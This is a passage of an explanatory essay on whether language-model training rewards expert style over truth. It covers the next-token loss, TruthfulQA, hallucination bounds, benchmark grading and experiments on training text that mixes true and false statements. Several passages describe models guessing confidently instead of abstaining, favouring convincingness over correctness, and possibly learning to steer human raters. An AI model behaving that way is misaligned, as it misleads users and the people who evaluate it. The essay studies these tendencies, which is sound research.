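# Expert style, causal validity and truth in language model training

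## The argument and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to answer medical questions, write software and work on mathematical proofs. The models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Some researchers think this training teaches a model to sound like knowledgeable people more readily than it teaches what those people know, and that developers should therefore make truth a separate goal of training. Other researchers think a model cannot get much better at sounding knowledgeable without also learning what knowledgeable people know.

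### How developers make a language model

Developers start by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Insulin" might be one token and "hypoglycaemia" four or five. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token the author actually wrote. Developers repeat this process, called next-token prediction, over trillions of tokens.

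The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token N | all earlier tokens)]

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Take a text that opens with "Exogenous insulin" (insulin given as a drug), and suppose the model gives 60% to "lowers" and 2% to "raises" as the next word. If the author wrote "lowers", that word adds 0.51 to the sum, using natural logarithms and ignoring the minus sign in front. If the author wrote "raises", it adds 3.91, and the adjustment makes "raises" more likely after those words in future. The calculation needs the author's text and the model's probabilities. Nobody's blood sugar enters into it.

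Robert Wright, in a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), points out that models begin training with nothing like a dictionary but still develop a subtle system for representing what words mean.

This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI systems that pursue goals, stresses that a base model learns to predict every type of person in its training text, so the opening of a text tends to elicit one particular persona.

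Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further, first on chosen examples of good answers and then on rewards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, and a second program learns to predict their ratings and scores the model's output in their place. Developers can also reward answers that a machine can check, such as code that passes its tests. Still, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies the two main driving forces of learning in current general-purpose systems as predicting how a text continues and giving answers that human raters will like. An answer can be a likely continuation and please raters but still be wrong.

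### Style, truth and two kinds of validity

The style of a text consists of the features that could stay the same if its claims were changed from true to false, such as vocabulary, format, hedging and the form of its citations. A statement is true if it describes things as they are, regardless of who wrote it or how many people believe it. Four versions of one medical claim show how style and truth can vary separately.

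| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Expert style | Exogenous insulin lowers plasma glucose, in part by suppressing hepatic glucose production. | Exogenous insulin raises plasma glucose, in part by stimulating hepatic glucose production. |
| Plain style | Insulin shots bring your blood sugar down, partly because your liver makes less sugar. | Insulin shots push your blood sugar up, partly because your liver makes more sugar. |

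A reader who knows no pharmacology cannot choose between the two expert sentences, because they share their grammar, their Latinate vocabulary and even the hedge "in part". Abram Demski (2026), in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, proposes a property that would distinguish them in practice. A model's answer to a purely factual question should depend on the information in a text and should stay the same when someone rewords the text. A model that rated the plain true sentence as less likely to be true than the expert one would fail that test.

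Style is still some evidence of knowledge. Among human writers, people who use a field's vocabulary well usually know more about the field, which is why readers rely on style. But even when experts agree, they can be wrong. For decades most physicians blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, while a bacterium was causing a large share of them.

A text has causal validity when the cause it gives really does produce the effect, so that changing the cause would change the effect as described. The sentence "Patients with nicotine-stained fingers develop lung cancer more often, because the pigment passes through the skin and reaches the lungs" states a real correlation but gives the wrong cause. Scrubbing off the stains would not change the cancer rate, whereas giving up cigarettes would lower it. The stains are still useful evidence, and a program that predicts diagnoses from photographs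 of hands could use them. The mistake matters only when somebody acts on the explanation or asks what would happen if they did.

An argument is inferentially valid when each step follows from the steps before it, whether or not its statements are true. "All diabetes drugs are injected; metformin is a diabetes drug; so metformin is injected" is valid, even though its first statement is false and metformin comes as a tablet. "Some diabetes drugs are injected; insulin is a diabetes drug; so insulin is injected" contains only true statements, but the conclusion does not follow, because "some" leaves open whether insulin is among them. Someone who checks only final answers would accept the invalid argument and reject the valid one.

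### The argument in five premises

1. The loss scores the probability of text, and most of what a model can gain on it comes from style and general regularities. Grammar and medical register go a long way towards settling the expert sentence about insulin. Two words, "lowers" and "suppressing", decide whether it is true.

2. Text mixes true and false statements, and nothing in the loss directly favours the true ones. The word "directly" matters here. If true statements outnumber false ones, or fit together better, a model may come to favour them anyway, by way of the statistics of the text.

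3. A model can therefore master expert style without the causal content or the valid steps. People manage this too. The forum post *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* observes that writers who pretend to know more than they do often dwell on technical detail and pass over large conceptual holes, and that language models frequently do likewise when someone asks them a hard conceptual question.

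4. Whatever models represent of truth is not reliably separate from style, or not reliably used. These are different failures. A model might run "true" and "sounds like a specialist" together in its internal workings. Or it might keep a clean internal record of what is true and produce the impressive falsehood all the same.

5. Truth should therefore get its own label or signal in training. A label marks the data, for example by recording that a certain source made a claim without presenting the claim as fact. A signal is a reward that depends on whether an answer is right, whatever a human rater thought of it.

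The argument could fail in several places. Even if a model can learn expert style without substance, actual models may not do so, and a large enough model trained on enough text might learn both. The argument also depends on premise 4 more than the premise's cautious wording suggests. If models already represented truth separately from style, and people could extract it, developers might need only a good tool for extracting it and could leave the training objective unchanged. Even if premise 4 is true, it matters who assigns the labels, because a labeller who judges by expert style would bring that style back into the training signal.

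### Who holds the view and who rejects it

The five-premise form is a reconstruction that combines points from several writers with different concerns. None of them would accept all of it unchanged.

The complaint about style comes from Demski, who works mainly on the mathematical theory of agents. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) he wrote that models show "a very high preference for convincingness over correctness" whenever the two conflict. He based this on flawed proofs that 2024 models had given him. He partly attributed the problem to language models having a single probability distribution over possible continuations, which gives them no natural way to distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what to write next. For example, a model may split its probability between "Insulin" and "The hormone" at the start of a sentence because either wording would do, or between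 "1921" and "1923" because it is uncertain about the year of a discovery.

In replies to readers of that post, Demski blamed current training methods in general, not just next-token prediction, for a mixture of reasons that he said he did not fully know. His 2026 post goes further and conflicts with premise 2 as people usually state it. He argues that predicting the next token "is actually a type of truth" because the text is real data about the world. In his view, base models contain a great deal of knowledge but lack "handles" by which people could get at it, and chat training damages the underlying statistical model. He wants labels mainly as a way to know which question the model is answering.

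Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and scientific director of the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, approaches the problem through training data and objectives. His talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) started from the fact that much of what people write is untrue, because writers have their own intentions or are mistaken. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes training data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", and a model that explains why people wrote what they wrote instead of imitating them. The paper calls a model honest if its probabilities are calibrated (claims given 80% turn out true 80% of the time) and unaffected by what its answers might bring about. Such a model can still be wrong if its data are poor or its computing time runs short.

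Bengio and colleagues worry most about hidden goals, rather than expert style. A model that imitates people may take on human drives, and one that raters reward for pleasing answers may learn to steer the raters. Their paper thus supports premises 2 and 5 much more than it supports premise 3. Bengio told 80,000 Hours (2026) that training an honest system requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. Those changes would take a lot of work, since the LawZero paper sets requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. Demski has said that his ideas share a lot with Bengio's programme.

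According to the main rival view, predicting expert text well enough requires knowing what the experts know. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel (2023) that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that an imitator could make up a plausible results section for a scientific paper, while a predictor has to assign high probability to the results the scientists actually got.

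Knowing what a geoscientist or physician knows takes more than understanding language, and some prominent critics of the "autocomplete" picture defend only the claim that models understand language. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in conference remarks reported by R&D World that people understand language in much the same way as these models do, and that the models are "not just autocomplete". He may well be right, but a model could represent the meaning of "raises" perfectly and still be wrong about what insulin does.

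Sutskever's claim does extend to facts, but only for a model that predicts "well enough". It describes where better and better prediction leads, and doesn't specify how close a given model is. He was frank about the gap at the time. When Patel asked why language models might turn out to have created little economic value by 2030, he chose reliability, meaning that users would still have to double-check everything. Two and a half years later, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which fits poorly with the idea that they had by then understood the reality behind their text.

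A reader of *Anti-Slop Interventions?* raised a different objection, that the gap between convincingness and correctness needs no explanation of its own. The reader argued that an AI that produces polished nonsense simply works poorly, and that ordinary progress will fix this because nobody can reach ambitious goals with ideas that merely sound good. Demski replied that it depends on how soon the errors show. Developers quickly discard a proposal that fails its first test, so training on such tests makes models better at passing them. Proposals that look fine for months before they fail provide no such correction, and in those cases he expects models to keep becoming more convincing faster than they become right.

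## What the next-token loss rewards

According to premise 1, most of the reduction in loss available to a model comes from learning style and general regularities. Arithmetic can check part of this claim, because a sentence's total loss is the sum of a loss for each token, and one can calculate how much of that total depends on getting the sentence's finding right.

### One finding in a thirty-token sentence

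Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the loss for whole texts as

loss = average, over texts x drawn from p, of −log p̂(x)

where p is the distribution the training texts come from and p̂ is the distribution the model has learned. The name for this quantity is cross-entropy. By the chain rule of probability, p̂(x) is the product of the model's probabilities for each token given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum with one cost per token. With logarithms to base 2 the costs come out in bits. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave 1/4 costs 2.

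The results section of a drug trial might contain the sentence "In adults over seventy, mean grip strength after twelve weeks of treatment had increased significantly compared with placebo (p = 0.03)." Suppose the sentence is 30 tokens long and the finding depends entirely on the word "increased", which would have been "decreased" if the result had been the opposite. The figures below are invented for illustration.

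| Model | Cost of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Gives all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability | 468 bits |
| Writes fluently at 2 bits a token, and gives "increased" a probability of 0.5 | 60 bits |
| Writes just as fluently, and gives "increased" a probability of 0.95 | 59.07 bits |

Fluency reduces the loss by 408 bits. Knowing the finding reduces it by another 0.93 bits, about 1.5% of the 60 that were left, but only when the confident model is right. When the trial found a decrease, a model that gave "decreased" a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 4.32 bits on that word, compared with 1 bit for a model that gave it 0.5. If the confident model's 95% confidence is justified, so that it is wrong one time in twenty, the average reduction is 0.71 bits.

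There is a good reply to the arithmetic so far, which favours premise 1. Once a model has learned grammar and medical register, it can still save the bit for the finding. Much of the remaining 60 bits is also impossible for any model to predict, because the author could have written "participants" for "adults" or put the placebo first. If 50 of the 60 bits reflect such free choices, the finding makes up about 9% of the 10 that a better model could still save.

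Repetition across documents also increases the reward for learning a fact. If a finding appears in a thousand abstracts, reviews and news stories, knowing it can reduce the total loss on the training text by up to 930 bits, and training adjusts the weights towards it many times. Repetition within one document adds little, since a model that has read "increased" in the abstract can copy it in the discussion. A finding that appears in one obscure paper leads to only one adjustment. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for rare findings than for well-known ones such as the effect of insulin on blood sugar.

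A model that predicts "increased" lowers its loss by 0.93 bits even if the researchers made up their data. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the text, which is fixed, plus a penalty for any difference between the model's distribution p̂ and the text's distribution p, so it is lowest when the two match. Suppose 70% of documents answer a question one way and 30% the other, and nothing else in the documents tells the two groups apart. The model with the lowest loss then gives the answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, even if the minority is right. Experiments on contradictory corpora can test how real models treat such mixtures.

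### Predicting a text and imitating its author

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote the page could choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write down 8,633. A model that has read "8,633" has to factor it to predict "89". His other example uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Someone can fill a page with codes, each followed by its original text, with almost no effort. An imitator would only need to produce pairs that look right, but a predictor would have to work out the text from the code, which means breaking the function.

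Predicting a text can thus be harder than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same point to argue against the idea that a model trained on human writing cannot be smarter than the smartest writers. Both sources are right that the loss does not impose this limit.

But Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not factor large numbers. The loss would reward predicting the bits in his examples, but no model will manage it. The drug trial lies somewhere in between. The researchers read "increased" off their data, while a model has to do a lot of work to infer that one bit from what it has learned about muscle and ageing, unless the trial appeared in another document it was trained on.

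One reader of the post raised a related objection, that its title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while its argument only establishes what task their developers train them on. Critics also disputed the claim that this task is harder than being human. They argued that the lowest loss possible in theory is weak evidence of what a system with limited computing steps will reach. A defender replied that the post needs only the weaker claim that the loss still favours improvement in a model that has reached human ability. That claim holds up, but like Sutskever's, it leaves open how far any given model has progressed.

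Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly complains that people on the other side, who stress next-token prediction, confuse the task that shaped a system with the way the system works. This is a fair warning about premise 1 too, because we cannot determine what a model contains from what the loss rewards alone.

Sutskever's best-known example comes from a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after GPT-4 launched. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the criminal's name, and the model has to predict that name. He argues that the better the model predicts such words, the better it understands the text.

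The culprit's name contributes very little to the total loss. In a book of 120,000 tokens with six equally likely suspects (again invented numbers), it accounts for 2.6 of about 240,000 bits, or about a thousandth of one per cent. Sutskever could answer that a model which has understood the plot will also predict many other words better, such as those in the guilty character's evasions. That seems right, but the model may also predict the name quite well without following the clues, because writers of detective novels like to pick an unlikely culprit.

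The deeper problem with using a novel is that its author decides who the murderer is, so predicting the name on the last page and getting the facts right are the same task. A trial report can be wrong, so predicting what it says is a different task from getting the facts right.

Sutskever also offered evidence from real models. Before GPT-1, OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Models that had never processed an image could correctly place red closer to orange than to blue. These results support his claim that prediction can teach a model about the process that produced the text. But the review network's unit tracked how the reviewer felt about the product, and a reviewer can be happy with a bad product. In the colour example, the text and the facts agree, because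 sighted people rarely write that red is closer to blue than to orange.

A perfect predictor would need a great deal of information about the world, including about authors' mistakes. Given the first half of a 1970 textbook chapter on stomach ulcers, it would predict the old account of their causes, even if it had inferred the bacterial cause from other texts. If a user's question resembles one from an old exam, the most likely continuation may still be the old answer.

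Yudkowsky draws the same distinction to argue that a predictor can be more capable than the people it predicts. He compares it to an actress who guesses which errors a person will make and then performs them, without being as error-prone as that person. It also follows that a capable predictor will produce falsehoods whenever the text it is predicting would contain them. Sutskever made a similar point to Huang. He said that a language model predicts how a random piece of internet text with a given opening would continue, and that a truthful assistant "requires additional training". He thought of that training as telling the model how to behave rather than teaching it new knowledge.

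The argument from prediction is thus a reply to premise 3, that a model can master the style without the content. It does not affect premise 2, and it makes more plausible the half of premise 4 which says that a model may represent the truth without using it.

### Questions that people answer wrongly

Questions about popular misconceptions are a direct test, because the likely answer differs from the true one. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 short questions that they expected some people to answer falsely. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, answered that coughing can help.

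Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. They contrast it with failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1,241 times 123. The correct product is 152,643, and the training text did not make the wrong answer likely. Larger models fit their training text better, so they should make fewer multiplication mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

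An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" and "No comment" passed. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. The best model was GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers.

| Share of answers | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
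| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, a set of public models similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck.

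The mirror example also suggests that small models may score as more truthful because their answers are uninformative. This explains part of the trend, since larger models did give more informative answers. However, Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which models could not give uninformative answers. The larger models did worse there as well, and no model clearly beat random guessing.

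Lin and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the questions was causing the larger models' errors. They changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and larger models answered these control questions more truthfully. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. These checks are reasonable evidence that many of the false answers came from the training text, although Lin and colleagues admit that a weakness related to meaning rather than wording could also have contributed.

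The trend is more reliable than the absolute scores. Lin and colleagues tried questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. This left 437 of the 817 questions, and they wrote the other 380 using what they had learned from the first batch. This selection partly explains GPT-3's low score. GPT-Neo/J was not used in the filtering and showed a similar trend, which is some evidence that the filtering did not create the trend. The human score comes from one outsider, who answered 250 questions with internet access. A second outsider disagreed with the reference answers on 7% of a sample of 100.

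Prompting GPT-3 to be truthful made its answers considerably more truthful, but the share that were both true and informative did not change significantly between prompts. The prompt seems mainly to have made the model give noncommittal answers more often, so the rise in truthfulness doesn't show that GPT-3 already had the right answers and only needed a better prompt.

Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do better if developers also changed the prompts or trained them further on something other than imitating web text. Their appendix reports gains for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, though these models still scored far below humans. Kalai and colleagues later cited several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The finding about size therefore applies to models that had mostly learned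 to predict text, with little or no training as assistants, and is poor evidence about how the assistants of 2026 answer the same questions. The questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so a recent model may score high partly because its training data included them.

TruthfulQA has a more basic limitation as evidence for the argument about expert style. Its false answers are mostly folk beliefs, such as the advice to cough during a heart attack, which medical writers do not give. A model that imitated experts more closely would therefore have scored better. The benchmark supports premise 2 because it shows false text leading to false answers, but it barely tests cases where a model writes like a specialist and is wrong. Lin and colleagues warn that a strong score would not imply truthfulness in a specialised field.

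### Errors from text that contains none

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true text would still, in general, produce falsehoods. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The proof compares generating text with a simpler task. It divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that every training text is valid. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates falls in E.

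Now build a test called Is-It-Valid. Half its items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn at random, each as likely as any other. Any language model can take this test, because it gives each text a probability. Count the model as answering "valid" when that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as answering "error" otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of items it gets wrong. The theorem, for the case without prompts, is

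err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration at the cutoff 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts to which it assigns a probability above the cutoff and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The test's two possible mistakes show why the bound holds. If the model accepts an error as valid, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts a tenth of all errors generates errors more than a tenth of the time. If the model rejects many valid texts, many training texts lie below the cutoff. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training distribution does. The valid texts there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so errors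 must make up the rest.

Next-token training should leave δ small. If a model gives too much total probability to the texts above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down would lower its loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

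The bound is higher when valid texts are harder to recognise. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad and will seldom misspell. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if Adam Kalai's appears nowhere in the training text, a model cannot tell it from the 364 wrong dates, but it has learned that a sentence beginning "Adam Kalai was born on" continues with a date.

For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If someone has recorded a thousand birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species so far, about 20% of further birds should belong to species they haven't recorded. In the same way, if 20% of birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors are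 on birthdays the model never saw, and the birthdays it saw once are used only to estimate how many unseen ones there are.

The theorem itself is weaker than the rule of thumb. With probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of facts seen once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With sr at 20% and a hundred million examples, the bound comes to about 18% before subtracting δ. With a million examples it is under 8%.

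This result resembles premise 1, since training teaches spelling and manner reliably and one-off facts badly, but the cause is different. In premise 1 the training text contains the information and the loss gives little reward for learning it, whereas a missing birthday is not in the text at all. The proof covers any model fitted to a distribution of texts, including models that don't predict one token at a time.

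The difference matters for premise 5. The theorem already assumes error-free training text, so perfect truth labels could not make the data any cleaner. Labels would not give a model Kalai's birthday. They might help it learn when to say that it does not know, and such a model would escape the bound by being badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, stresses that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

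The bound is also nearly uninformative for the drug trial. With one right word and one wrong word, |V|/|E| equals 1 and the right-hand side can hardly rise above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions. With two options, it implies that a model errs at least as often as the best classifier that can be built from any model of the same type. If models of that type could learn enough physiology to recognise the right direction every time, this bound would also be zero. The rule about facts seen once assumes that answers are random and independent of each other, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of drug effects. Someone who knows how a drug acts can often predict the result of a trial that nobody has described. So for most of science and medicine, the theorem does not weaken Sutskever's claim about understanding.

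Another objection concerns how these proofs define truth. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala and notes that it has no notion of truth based on meaning. In that framework, a fact is any statement that can occur in the distribution of documents, so if the corpus comes from Wikipedia, a true sentence that is absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The 2025 paper is more flexible because it allows any division of plausible texts into V and E, as long as the training text falls in V. Its theorem would therefore also hold if E contained rude or misspelled texts. The theorem shows when a model will produce text outside the kind it learned from, and calling that text false requires the added assumption that the training text was true.

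### Graders that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a base model to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining guesses largely on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model gives a date that has a 10% chance of being right, it earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score and usually raises it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

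*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered each question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. A developer who judged models by accuracy would have rejected the change. The researchers therefore propose scoring rules that reward abstaining and are stated in the question.

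It is hard to dispute that binary grading favours guessing, but less clear how much this affects the models people use. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, in choosing both data and algorithms, but their paper includes no measurement of how much of any model's guessing comes from this. Human raters who prefer confident answers could also encourage guessing, even without leaderboards. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released after o4-mini, gets slightly fewer answers right but makes far fewer errors, so at least one developer was willing to accept that trade-off.

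## Learning from text that mixes true and false statements

According to premise 2, nothing in the loss directly favours true statements over false ones. A model copies the proportions of conflicting answers when nothing else in the documents distinguishes the true answers from the false ones, but real text often contains other clues. People who get a sum wrong usually give different wrong answers, while everyone who gets it right gives the same one. A web page that is wrong about one vaccine is also more likely to be wrong about the next. Several researchers have trained small models on text with known errors to find out whether models can learn to use such clues from prediction alone.

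### Errors that disagree with each other

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained models from scratch on school mathematics, such as solving equations and simplifying expressions. In the main experiment, the training text contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution, and did not label which was correct. For example, the correct solution might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, while the wrong one might reach 2x + 11 through a random error. The models had between 3.5 million and 86 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

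A test that counts how often a trained model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution is misleading when there are several ways to be wrong. Suppose half of the solutions to a type of problem in the training text are correct, and the wrong half splits evenly into four forms. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong form 0.125. The correct solution then has the higher probability in every comparison, even though the model has no preference for correct solutions.

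Krestnikov therefore lists all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and computes

share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong 1) + … + p(wrong n)]

For the model that only copies frequencies, this share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. A share above 50% therefore means that a model favours the correct solution more than it would by copying frequencies in the text. The two measures give very different results for the same models.

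| Weights | Pairs won by the correct solution | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

Only the largest model has a share above 50%. A model that hasn't learned the algebra spreads its probability over wrong answers whatever text it was trained on, so the smaller models' low shares don't show a preference for errors. In a related test on models trained on text with no errors, a 3.5-million-weight model had a share of 64%, while an 86-million-weight model reached 99.7%. Krestnikov also trained models on a second kind of text, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution. With that text, the share was already above 50% at 12 million weights and was 59.4% at 86 million.

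The model with the lowest loss would have a share of 50%, so the extra nine points do not lower the loss. They presumably come from how a network of limited size learns. Learning a rule of algebra helps it predict thousands of solutions, whereas learning a random slip helps with only one. With four different wrong solutions for each correct one, the largest models still gave the correct solution a share of 36%, compared with 20% for a model that copies frequencies.

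The pairwise test does measure something useful in practice. If a user takes the model's most probable answer, the correct answer can rank first even with a probability of 50% or less, because scattered errors divide the remaining probability among many wrong answers. The 86-million-weight models trained on scattered errors solved 53% of 500 problems when they wrote out their most probable solution, while models of the same size trained on consistent errors solved 36%. A similar effect probably helps large models answer common questions correctly even when their training text contains many false statements about the subject.

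### Errors that a model can predict

In the comparison with consistent errors, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the example above always comes out as 2x + 5. The models then showed no preference for the correct solution. On problems where the two solutions were equally long, the correct solution's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, depending on model size.

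When the false rule is consistent, the model prefers whichever rule is more common. The smallest models preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used it, and in 90% when 80% did. Each problem has only one wrong answer here, so the splitting among wrong answers that distorts other pairwise results does not affect these.

Random errors differ from errors that follow a consistent rule in two ways. They take many forms, and the model cannot predict which form will appear. To separate these two properties, Krestnikov made false answers by adding offsets to the correct product, and varied how the offset was chosen. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed offsets to add, so the wrong answers still took many forms but a model could learn to predict them. Krestnikov scored the random and digit-selected versions against the same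 set of wrong answers, using larger models.

| Wrong answers in the training text | Share of the correct answer, 474 million weights | Share, 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| Chosen by one digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| Produced by one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |

When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49% for the model with 474 million weights. The preference for correct answers therefore depends on whether the model can predict the errors. The number of forms the errors take is not enough to produce that preference.

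The experiment does not establish that predictable errors make the model prefer falsehood, even though the correct answer's share of the probability was 43%. The correct answer had 65% when compared with only the wrong answer that the text would have used. Its overall share fell below half only because the model also gave some probability to the other offsets on the list. The model may have just been less sure of the correct answer. The random and digit-selected texts also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned multiplication equally well.

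Krestnikov also tested the idea on ordinary prose by replacing the names, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the same replacement applied everywhere, as if every mention of Norway had become Peru, models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the facts in this test either. With random replacements they preferred the original in about 70% of pairs, but this number means little because there are so many false versions that a model which only copied frequencies would prefer the original in nearly every pair. Measuring the share instead doesn't help, because even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia had a share below 6% against the 2,800 or so possible replacements.

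The original explanation for these results was compression. A model that predicts text well can also encode it briefly, and a correct rule takes less space than a long list of unrelated errors. If compression were the reason, the preference for truth should grow gradually as the false system becomes more complicated. Early results seemed to confirm this prediction. The smallest models chose the correct solution in 47% of pairs with one false rule and in 88% with ten false rules mixed at random.

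Krestnikov has since withdrawn this as evidence for compression. The correct solution's share actually fell, from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten. It had appeared to gain only because the wrong answers were split among more rules. In another experiment, a false rule contained between 1 and 64 separate constants. At 86 million weights, the correct solution's share was 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64, the opposite of what compression predicts. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main result, since a single false rule should have left the share at 50%. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule decide the outcome.

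The paper is a much-revised, single-author preprint, and its models are small and trained mostly on formal mathematics. An early version reported an 83% preference for correct solutions, measured by pairs, but the controlled figure is much smaller. The author withdrew the claims that failed and published the code, which makes the remaining results easier to trust. With that one exception, the models showed no preference against a consistent false rule in any setting tested, from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion weights. The preference against random errors is less certain. On a different test set, a GPT-2 model with 413 million weights barely showed it, with a share of 51.2%, while a newer architecture of about the same size reached 56.8%.

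### Sources that are usually right

In Krestnikov's texts, nothing about a wrong solution shows who wrote it. Most real text contains clues about its source, and Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models use these clues to tell truth from falsehood. They contrast the US Centers for Disease Control, which writes that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, with the conspiracy site InfoWars, which claims that contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Reliable sources tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They call such a group of sources a truthful persona. A model that infers the persona behind a text can predict the text's next claim better than one that relies only on how common each claim is.

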